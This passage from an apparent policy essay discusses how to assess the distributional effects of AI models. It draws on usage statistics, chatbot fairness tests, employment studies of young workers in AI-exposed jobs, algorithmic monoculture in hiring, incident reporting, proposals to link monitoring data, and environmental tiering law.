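A distributional assessment needs to know what women use a model for, whereas OpenAI's files give the share of each topic's messages that come from women. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Suppose users with feminine names sent 55% of the messages about writing in September 2026 (the other two figures are in the table above). Then

P(writing | feminine) = P(feminine | writing) × P(writing) / P(feminine) = 0.55 × 0.214 / 0.518 = 22.7%.

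So about 23% of these users' messages would be about writing. This figure is approximate because the overall share for writing includes people whose names OpenAI couldn't classify.

A group's share of messages can differ from its share of users. If 20 people in group X send 30 messages each and 80 people in group Y send five each, X accounts for 60% of the messages but only 20% of the users. A developer can avoid overrepresenting heavy users by sampling users first and then a few messages from each, as Chatterji and colleagues did for part of their study.

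Some users also get more out of a conversation than others. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Adjusting for the task, the country and other factors reduced the gap to about 4 points. Claude judged which conversations were successful, and people who had got little out of it may have stopped using it before the study. But if practice explains even part of the gap, groups that started late may get less from the same number of conversations.

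Precision falls quickly as groups get smaller. In a simple random sample of a million messages, a share of 28.1% has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. For a country with 1,000 messages in the sample, the margin for the same share is nearly 3 points. OpenAI also adds random noise to every figure so that nobody can work out whether a particular message was in the data, and this noise distorts small groups the most.

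It also suppresses any figure based on 100 messages or fewer. At the June 2025 rate of about 79 billion messages a month, each message in a sample of a million stands for roughly 79,000, so a suppressed figure could represent almost 8 million messages. The rule protects members of a small linguistic minority, but it also makes it harder to find out whether the model serves them badly.

### A fairness test weighted by real use

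Usage data can also improve the tests described earlier, which mostly use invented cases. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name from earlier chats, answers people differently because of their names. They took the opening messages of real chats and had the model answer each one as if the user had a different name. They used only the opening message because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

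A second language model then compared the answers for differences in quality, such as accuracy, and for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fitted it. If 3% of pairs fitted the stereotype and 2.5% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.5%.

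The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and millions of chats. It found no significant differences in quality. For random English messages, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate varied considerably by task and was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

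Weighting by use explains how both results can be true. If *w(u)* is the share of use *u* in all messages and *r(u)* its rate of stereotypes, the overall rate is

R = Σ w(u) × r(u).

Suppose children's bedtime stories make up 2% of messages and have a problem rate of 2%, while everything else has a rate of 0.02%. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0002, or about 0.06%. An assessor needs both the rate for stories and the overall rate, because with only the first they would overestimate the problem for most users, and with only the second they would miss it in the stories. Only the developer knows the real share of messages that each use makes up.

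Eloundou and colleagues checked the second model's judgements against people's. The two sets of judgements matched closely for gender but less well for race, so the finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer is less certain. The 66 tasks they examined separately covered only about a third of messages. Because they kept each message the same and changed only the name, their test can't detect whether the model handles one group's dialect poorly.

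The study covers only fairness to users. Eloundou and colleagues note that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, and that OpenAI prohibits some high-stakes automated decisions. But a ban doesn't stop every recruiter, and a rejected applicant loses more than a user who gets a clichéd story. No developer appears to have published a newer study of this kind. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private chats, but another developer could apply the method to its own users' chats.

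### Businesses, downloaded models and people who are not users

OpenAI's figures for individual accounts leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex. Its *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, but it also describes only people with individual accounts. It leaves out, for example, a bank that builds ChatGPT's underlying model into its own software.

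Anthropic's sample includes requests that reach it directly through its API, but not those that go through another company's platform. It found that automated sales and outreach at least doubled its share of direct API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. But Anthropic can't tell from a request to draft a sales email how many people will receive the email or who they are. The counts are also hard to compare with those from the app, because coding software splits one job into many small requests.

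A developer has even less information about how people use an open model, because it doesn't receive their requests. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may serve a single hobbyist and another a million customers. The developer would have to ask the companies that run the model, or survey the public.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to review what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects (*2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, 2026). It concluded that developers that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Guidance on reporting exists for open models, but it is hard to put into practice, so less reporting takes place.

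Partnership on AI rated the leading organisations' progress on sharing usage information as "significant". It rated the other organisations lower, though its summary gives the rating as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. According to its review, the public now has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

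For a distributional assessment, the most serious omission from usage statistics is people who are affected by the model but never use it. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into an assistant. The statistics record one work-related conversation with one user, and possibly the recruiter's gender, inferred from their name. They don't include the 200 applicants, who have the most to lose.

A developer could correct part of this with a method it already has. Anthropic can use Clio to answer almost any question about a conversation, so it could check whether the user is making a decision about other people, what kind of decision it is, and roughly how many people it concerns. The answers would be rough and wouldn't include the applicants' ethnicity or what happened to them, but they would at least show whether screening affects thousands of people or millions.

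Outside researchers might ask such questions if developers let them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use. Anthropic collected the data for them, and they analysed the totals independently. The company acknowledges that developers' published analyses often address the developers' questions instead of the researchers'.

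### Estimating the uses that a sample missed

Even a large sample misses some of the uses on the developer's own platform. The Good-Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an estimate of how much. If *N* is the number of conversations in the sample and *N₁* the number of categories that appear exactly once, then

share of future use in unseen categories ≈ N₁ / N.

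If 120 categories appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation belongs to a category not in the sample is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. This is because a conversation removed at random from the sample has a 1.2% chance of belonging to a category that none of the other 9,999 share. The next conversation to arrive is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 10,000 conversations instead of 9,999.

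A small share of use can cause a large share of harm. If the unseen uses make up a share *s* of all use and are on average *k* times as harmful as the rest, their share of all harm is

s × k / (s × k + 1 − s).

With *s* = 1.2% and *k* = 50, this is 0.6 / 1.588, or about 38%. With *k* = 10 it is about 11%. Both values of *k* are invented, and nobody can learn the true one by counting conversations. But the calculation shows that a developer can't dismiss uses it hasn't seen just because they are rare.

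The result depends on how finely the developer sorts its conversations. A million messages will fill all 24 of OpenAI's categories many times over, so the rule would give an estimate of zero unseen use, which would mean only that no broad category was missing. Clio's groups don't work well either, because its sorting method tends to put an isolated conversation into the nearest group, and Clio then discards the smallest groups. The developer would need a separate set of narrow labels and would have to count those that occur only once before removing them. It could safely publish that count without describing the conversations. Mistaken labels would still inflate the estimate, because a misread conversation can look like a new kind of use.

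For internal safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. A developer could examine some of the rarest uses this way, but would have to weigh the benefit against the intrusion on users' privacy. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The rule also assumes that the mix of uses is stable and that the sample represents it. A sample taken in May would contain few of the tax questions people ask in April. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in Claude's app, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. New abilities change the mix more abruptly. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, the company used Clio to look for risks it hadn't anticipated,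 because no earlier sample could have contained them.

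## Tracing use to harms and benefits

A developer can't tell from the number of conversations about fractions whether pupils learned anything. To estimate *v*, the average effect of a use on each person it reaches, an assessor needs three things that usage records rarely contain: an outcome such as a test score, a comparison with what would have happened without the model, and the group each person belongs to.

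The comparison is the hardest part to get, because nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without a tutor. Suppose pupils who use an AI tutor score 70 on average and other pupils score 61. The tutor may have caused little of this 9-point gap. A year earlier, before anyone had the tutor, the future users averaged 64 and the others 58. The users have since improved by 6 points and the others by 3, so a better estimate of the tutor's effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the tutor, which may be false if the most motivated pupils signed up.

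An average gain of 3 points can mean a gain of 5 points for pupils in group X and 1 point for an equal number in group Y, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each group.

### Ways to find a comparison

| Design | Who is compared | Likely cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People who get the assistant by lottery, and people who don't | The assistant, for the tasks and people in the study |
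| Staggered roll-out | Offices that already have the product, and offices still waiting | The product, including its instructions and staff training, if nothing else changed in the same order |
| Adoption surveys linked to administrative records | Workers or firms that adopted AI, and similar ones that didn't | AI tools, if adopters would otherwise have developed like the others |
| Exposure scores linked to administrative records | Occupations that AI could change a lot, and other occupations | At most AI as a whole, if nothing else separates these occupations |

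Only the first two designs come close to measuring the effect of one model, and even then the result depends on what would have been used instead. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 15% of job applicants from Y, a rival model would wrongly reject 14%, and human recruiters would wrongly reject 12%. The model adds 3 percentage points if it replaced the recruiters, but only 1 if employers would otherwise have bought the rival. If every developer compared its model with a rival's, each could truthfully report that its own model changed little, even though AI as a whole had made things worse for Y. An assessor should therefore give both figures.

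Experiments can also miss people outside the study. If a company with an AI assistant takes customers from a company without one, a comparison of the two will count the second company's loss as part of the assistant's benefit. Administrative records also cover people who lose out, but they rarely show who used which model.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment illustrates what an assessor can and cannot learn from administrative records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The study first appeared in August 2025, and its latest revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by a score for how much language models could speed up the work. A task counts fully if a model alone could at least halve the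 time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional tools. The score doesn't measure whether any employer uses AI.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but didn't lose or dismiss more of them. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the study found no sign of general job losses.

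The 2025 version reported a 13% decline, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The gap was already 15% in July 2025 by the present measure, so it has grown by 4 percentage points, not 6.

The study also uses Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks. There was no similar fall in occupations where people mainly use Claude for assistance. This is the study's closest link to a particular model, but it uses Claude conversations as a proxy for AI use in general, so it can't show how many jobs Claude itself affected.

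### What else could explain the gap

Critics objected to the study as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2026). One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates reduced the gap to 17.8 points, though the adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020.

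Education is a more serious problem. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points, and in a second sample it shrank to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI may be good at exactly the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But the pandemic may also have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the unadjusted gap includes an effect that AI didn't cause. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

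A difference in education between occupations can't fully explain the gap, because the gap also appears among occupations with few graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose figures now run to the first half of 2026, provides similar evidence. In the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI rose most, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9%, and the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree by about 15%.

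The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap, since it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large census survey, which was within the margin of error of zero. According to a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

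Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in public data. In a version from November 2026, they compare employment before ChatGPT with the end of 2025, using logarithms, in which a change of −0.10 is a fall of roughly 10%. Young workers' employment changed by −0.143 in exposed industries and +0.082 in others, a gap of −0.225. The same gap for older workers was about −0.047. The young therefore did worse by

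−0.225 − (−0.047) = −0.178.

Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed, and got −0.168 and −0.193. A relative decline of this size among the young can therefore have other causes. In the earlier downturns, however, exposed industries shed older workers too, whereas recently older workers' employment held up. The recent decline is also unusually large for a period without a downturn. Meng and Chen conclude that opportunities for the youngest workers have probably narrowed, but that the data aren't enough to attribute this to AI.

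Studies that compare adopters with non-adopters come closer to isolating AI's effect, but they disagree. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum's finding that American firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22%, starting in 2023. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier summary of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also held for early-career jobs.

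The Danish study has better data on who used AI, but its data end 18 months before the American payroll data, and AI has improved greatly since then. Denmark's labour market may also respond differently to AI. The American evidence justifies watching young workers closely, but it is too weak to enter 19% in the formula as AI's effect on them, and far too weak to divide that effect among developers.

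### Who gains most from an assistant

Inexperienced workers may lose job opportunities but still benefit most from AI once they are employed. Meng and Chen cite two studies in which AI raised less experienced workers' productivity. In one, a 2023 experiment, Noy and Zhang assigned 453 university-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40%, raised quality by 18%, and narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

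The second study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, used a staggered roll-out instead of a lottery. A company gave an AI assistant to its customer support staff at different times, and the researchers compared staff who already had it with those who didn't. Among 5,172 workers, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled workers. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

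These results don't contradict the payroll data, because they cover people who already had a task or a job. An employer whose new staff solve 30% more problems might hire more of them or decide it needs fewer. Higher productivity benefits the employer first, and the workers gain only if it leads to better pay, easier work or more secure jobs. Neither study shows how the gains vary by income or ethnicity, and both used models that are now old.

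### The same applicant rejected everywhere

Some harms appear only when an assessor examines deployments together. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use one model that makes identical mistakes, the same 100 people get all 1,000 rejections.

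Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records. The simple formula from the first section would also give the same result for both cases if every rejection counted as a loss of 5 units. But one rejection out of ten is a nuisance, while ten out of ten can mean months without work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker's alternative. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure what this does to the people affected. If *f₁* to *fₖ* are the failure rates of *k* systems, then

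H = share of people whom all k systems fail / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

"Picking on the Same Person" (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures how often several systems all fail the same person, divided by how often that would happen if their mistakes were independent. Independent mistakes would therefore give a value of 1. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Because a shared model doesn't guarantee shared errors, an assessor has to test the finished products.

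Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to commercial services in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, so H was nearly 5. The pattern held in all 11 datasets. Improving one service did little to reduce these shared failures. Only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that all its competitors had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed.

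*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined real hiring decisions, using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all of them with models that score how applicants play online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an older study, researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms that did not rely on one common screening vendor. Those applicants were rejected from every position about as often as chance would predict.

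When the researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant passed at least 52. But real people apply to a limited range of jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Combining results across deployments can also hide harm, as it did in the same data. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so the vendor's overall figures looked acceptable. When the researchers examined positions separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of the positions with enough data. An assessor therefore needs results for each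 deployment as well as the total.

### Language models in hiring

The vendor's models weren't language models, but tests of language models show similar agreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interview. With the language models, about 20% got none. Buying from different developers is therefore only a partial remedy, especially since more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

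Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also found advantages for other applicants. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, so shared preferences didn't reduce the number of jobs. When all firms used the same model, the favoured applicants got several offers and could choose the firm they liked best. With the shared model, people who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When firms chose at random, they were seven times as likely. A shared model can therefore help people who don't have time to send 30 applications, if it rates their CVs highly.

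The newest test separates agreement about qualifications from shared bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used ten open models from different developers. For each of 760 invented vacancies, each model chose between two candidates, one of whom appeared in eight versions that varied the name, to signal race and gender, and the graduation date, to signal age. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of candidates.

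Researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The 17.3% is not a rate of wrongful rejection, because most of the rise probably came from better judgement. The post-trained models relied more on qualifications and therefore agreed more often.

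The differences between groups are more worrying, because the candidates' qualifications were the same in all eight versions. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training reduced older candidates' chances in eight of the ten models, while its effects by race and gender were less consistent. A developer that tested only for race and gender, as many do, would have missed the age difference. But the models were fairly small and read short profiles instead of full CVs, so the figures may not hold for the products that employers use.

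### Why incident counts are not rates

Researchers can sometimes learn of harm from people who report it. Civil society groups run public databases of AI incidents, mostly compiled from the news. As with the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, the counts don't show how common a harm is, because

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports.

Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another. If people had 100 million conversations with the first and 5 million with the second, the first has 0.4 listed incidents per million conversations and the second has 2. The second chatbot therefore looks five times worse, even though it has fewer listed incidents. This comparison can still mislead if journalists pay more attention to one company than to the other.

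The share of harms that people report can also vary between groups. If a database contains 30 complaints each from groups X and Y, but 30% of victims in X complain and only 10% in Y do, then 100 people in X and 300 in Y were harmed. Complaints are likely to miss many harms to job applicants, who may not know that a model rejected them. An applicant rejected by ten employers that all used the same model cannot report this harm without knowing that they shared the model.

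Legal reporting duties can make the count more complete. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a screening tool could qualify. But most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Even with full compliance, the reports would leave out harms too small or gradual to count as serious. The authorities would also need to know how many people each system had affected to calculate a rate.

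### A proposal to link the data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should bring the missing pieces together. They distinguish information by who holds it:

- Companies that host models know which product builders use a model, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily.
- Product builders know what people use the application for, such as screening CVs or therapy.
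- Deployers, affected people, researchers and authorities know about incidents and wider effects, such as changes in employment.

For the screening model, a host could tell an authority which recruitment software firms send it requests. These firms could report how many employers they serve and how many CVs they process. The authority could then ask a sample of the employers for their decisions to check whether all of them were rejecting the same applicants. Stein and colleagues note that monitoring might reveal that many companies rely on a few AI systems to screen CVs.

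They want governments to take the lead because companies have little incentive to publish such data and outside researchers have little access to it. Governments could begin with voluntary requests and later make them compulsory. Other industries offer precedents, such as the aggregated data that payment companies give Britain's statistics office. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations of individual patients with data on a drug's effects across the population. It can then add warnings or withdraw the drug.

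The proposal has drawbacks, which its supporters acknowledge. Figures on use by sector could help competitors, and details of misuse could help criminals. An earlier article, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), warns that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. Having companies report totals instead would avoid most of that danger. The proposal works less well for open models that people run on their own machines.

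Stein and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that researchers could infer causal connections by combining the sources. Linked records would show outcomes and who used what, but employers that adopt AI would still differ in other ways from those that don't. The records would be much more useful if they included the date each deployer started using a model, because researchers could then treat the product's spread as a staggered roll-out.

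Parts of the proposal already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on use by topic and country, the EU has legislated for incident reports, and the Danish study linked adoption to government records. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now updates Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main employment results every month. But these efforts are separate and use different categories, and no government appears to have linked data on models, applications and outcomes as Stein and colleagues proposed.

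### Missing data on groups

Even linked records can't show which groups gain or lose unless they include people's group membership. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because employers decided whether the vendor could ask. The researchers could test for adverse effects on Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions because the others had too few applicants with a stated race. They think their results understate the harm.

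The law is one reason for such gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The prohibition doesn't cover age, gender or income, which makes it easier to study young workers than ethnic minorities. There are good reasons for the prohibition. An employer with a list of its applicants' religions can use it to discriminate, and a leak could endanger people.

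An assessor can guess people's groups from their names or addresses instead, but mistakes make disparities look smaller. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of X and 15% of Y, the groups are equally large, and the assessor puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates will be

X: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%

Y: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10% = 14%.

The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, and an assessor who doesn't know the error rate of the guesses can't correct for this. The guesses are also sensitive data, and some people may object to them more than to being asked directly.

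Measuring shared errors also conflicts with privacy in another way. Researchers can count the people rejected by every employer without knowing anyone's ethnicity, but they have to recognise the same person in different employers' records. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because one vendor had given each applicant a unique number. If employers buy from different vendors, somebody would have to match applicants across the vendors' records, and a careless system for doing so could become a blacklist.

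A trusted body such as a statistics office could reduce both risks. Employers would send it their decisions under coded identities, and it would add the group data it already holds and return only totals. This resembles how Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT users with their occupations. But in countries that don't record ethnicity, a statistics office would have no ethnicity data to add.

The AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, and the 2026 amendment widened that permission. This solves only part of the problem, because the permission doesn't require employers to ask applicants for the data, and applicants who expect discrimination have good reason not to provide it.

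## Dividing the assessment between developers, deployers and public bodies

No single organisation has all the facts a distributional assessment needs, so several have to share the work. Environmental law has long dealt with a similar problem by tiering. An agency first assesses a broad programme, before anyone has planned the individual projects, and then assesses each project when somebody proposes it.

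### Assessing a programme before its projects

US agencies call the broad study a programmatic environmental impact statement. In 2012, for example, the Bureau of Land Management and the Department of Energy completed one for solar power on federal land in six south-western states. They didn't know which companies would build what, but they could compare large areas by sunshine, wildlife and access to power lines. The Bureau then chose 17 zones for solar plants, totalling about 285,000 acres, and barred the plants from much larger areas. It also adopted standard conditions for construction, but left each plant's layout and water use to a later assessment.

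The EU's 2001 directive on strategic environmental assessment applies the same idea to plans and programmes in areas such as energy, transport and land use. Before adopting a plan, an authority must describe the plan's likely significant effects, compare reasonable alternatives and consult the public, and afterwards it must monitor the effects. The authority may leave out details that it can assess better at a later stage.

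The first tier, the broad study, settles the questions that are hardest to reopen. Someone assessing a single solar plant can move it away from a tortoise burrow, but can hardly reconsider whether the region should have solar plants. Later assessors can also build on the broad study instead of repeating it. Since 2023, US law has let agencies rely on such a study, called "programmatic", for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After five years, agencies must re-examine the study before relying on it.

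There is little evidence on how well tiering works. In 2015 the US Interior Department reported that it had reviewed the first three projects in one of the solar zones in about ten months, less than half the time earlier projects had taken. But the department was judging its own programme, and it had chosen zones where it expected few conflicts. The result suggests that tiering can save time, but it isn't evidence that tiering protects more wildlife. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites reviews of renewable energy projects in which early engagement with affected communities helped avoid later delays. This supports consulting people early, which tiering makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

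### The Seven County decision

Tiering fails if every assessor treats an effect as somebody else's responsibility. The US Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to do this in May 2025 with its decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Board's impact statement covered the construction and operation of the line but didn't analyse the effects of the extra drilling and refining, even though the railway's purpose was to increase oil production and the Board could have refused permission. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because of this omission.

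All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. An agency need not assess the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is reviewing, particularly if it has no authority over them and third parties would start them. Judges should also defer to the agency's view of where to draw the line. Some distant effects still count. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) gives the Court's example of erosion many miles downriver from a project, and suggests that the effects of closely interrelated projects may count too.

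The Court assumed that other authorities would assess the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls object that it offered no evidence for this assumption, and that more projects may become exempt from review. Within days, the Interior Department relied on the decision when it approved the expansion of a coal mine in Montana, arguing that it didn't have to analyse the burning of the coal because it had no control over it.

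The decision doesn't apply to AI companies, but a developer could similarly argue that its customers' hiring decisions are separate projects from its model. The comparison is weaker because the railway would be a common carrier, which can't refuse to transport oil, and the Court counted this in the Board's favour. A developer that sells access through an API can refuse customers who want to screen applicants, or require them to report their results, so it has a better reason than the Board to examine what they do.

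An older ruling is more useful for harms that build up across many deployments. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must consider several proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. But no agency receives proposals from 500 employers that plan to use the same screening model, so someone would have to be made responsible for collecting and assessing them together.

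### Requiring information instead of fair outcomes

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a division of work in which companies must gather and disclose information that others can act on once they know how a model will be used. A law on hiring software can instead require a particular outcome, for example that each group's selection rate be at least 80% of every other group's. No such figure makes sense for a model that might write poems or sort CVs.

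They assign duties to "providers" and "deployers". Providers make a model available for general use, and include platforms that host other companies' models. Deployers build a model into a product or use it internally.

Providers should study how their development decisions affect fairness later, including which biases survive further training and how well safeguards withstand attempts to break them. A provider that can't afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Providers should also disclose which deployers use their model and in which fields. Without this information, a provider and a product builder can blame each other for a biased product, and an auditor can't tell that ten employers used the same model on the same applicant.

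Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product adapts its answers to each user, what people use it for, and whether anyone has modified the model. They should also arrange evaluations before and after launch, with real and artificial data, by insiders and outsiders. These include a company's own benchmark tests before launch and incident reports from the public. Raman and colleagues would let deployers share data on users' social groups only with auditors and public agencies, because publishing it could endanger people such as undocumented immigrants.

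Like usage statistics, the duty to disclose users' groups leaves out rejected applicants. The evaluations could fill this gap if they included them.

Raman and colleagues don't require providers to make their training data fair, for three reasons. Researchers don't yet understand well how biases in a model's training carry over to its applications. What counts as representative data also depends on the use: CVs that represent applicants in Sweden may not represent those in Spain. Finally, removing offensive material can destroy a useful ability. A model altered to avoid racist language may no longer be able to find the clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

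These are good reasons to doubt that clean data can guarantee fairness, but weaker reasons to think that a developer's choices hardly matter. Most disparities shrank when Arzaghi and colleagues retrained models to be less stereotyped. Raman and colleagues accept that providers should correct clear and egregious problems.

A bigger difficulty is that a company could comply with all these duties, report a large gap between groups, and do nothing about it. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability. In hiring, discrimination law may put pressure on the company to reduce the gap. There may be no such law for tutoring in a minority language, so a public body would need the power to set conditions as well as collect reports.

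### How Dutch schools and universities assessed Copilot

The Netherlands has tried a shared assessment of a general-purpose product, though only for data protection. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, worked with the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can search an organisation's documents and emails, summarise them and draft new ones. A parallel assessment covered the central government's use of Copilot.

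In December 2024 SURF advised against using Copilot for the time being, according to the VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). The assessors had found four high risks. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the information security service for Dutch municipalities, summarises them from the government's assessment:

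- When people asked for the data on their use of Copilot, Microsoft gave incomplete and incomprehensible answers.
- Copilot could generate false or incomplete information about people, and users might trust it too readily.
- Microsoft didn't document exactly which personal data it collected about the use of Copilot.
- It could keep these data for as long as a user remained a customer plus 180 days, possibly more than ten years, which made it easier to identify people from coded records.

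Microsoft then negotiated with SURF and with SLM Rijk, the office that manages the central government's contracts with large software suppliers. Microsoft promised to provide a guide to its answers by 4 April 2025, and to describe in more detail which data it collected and how long it kept them. It also adopted a general limit of 18 months for diagnostic data.

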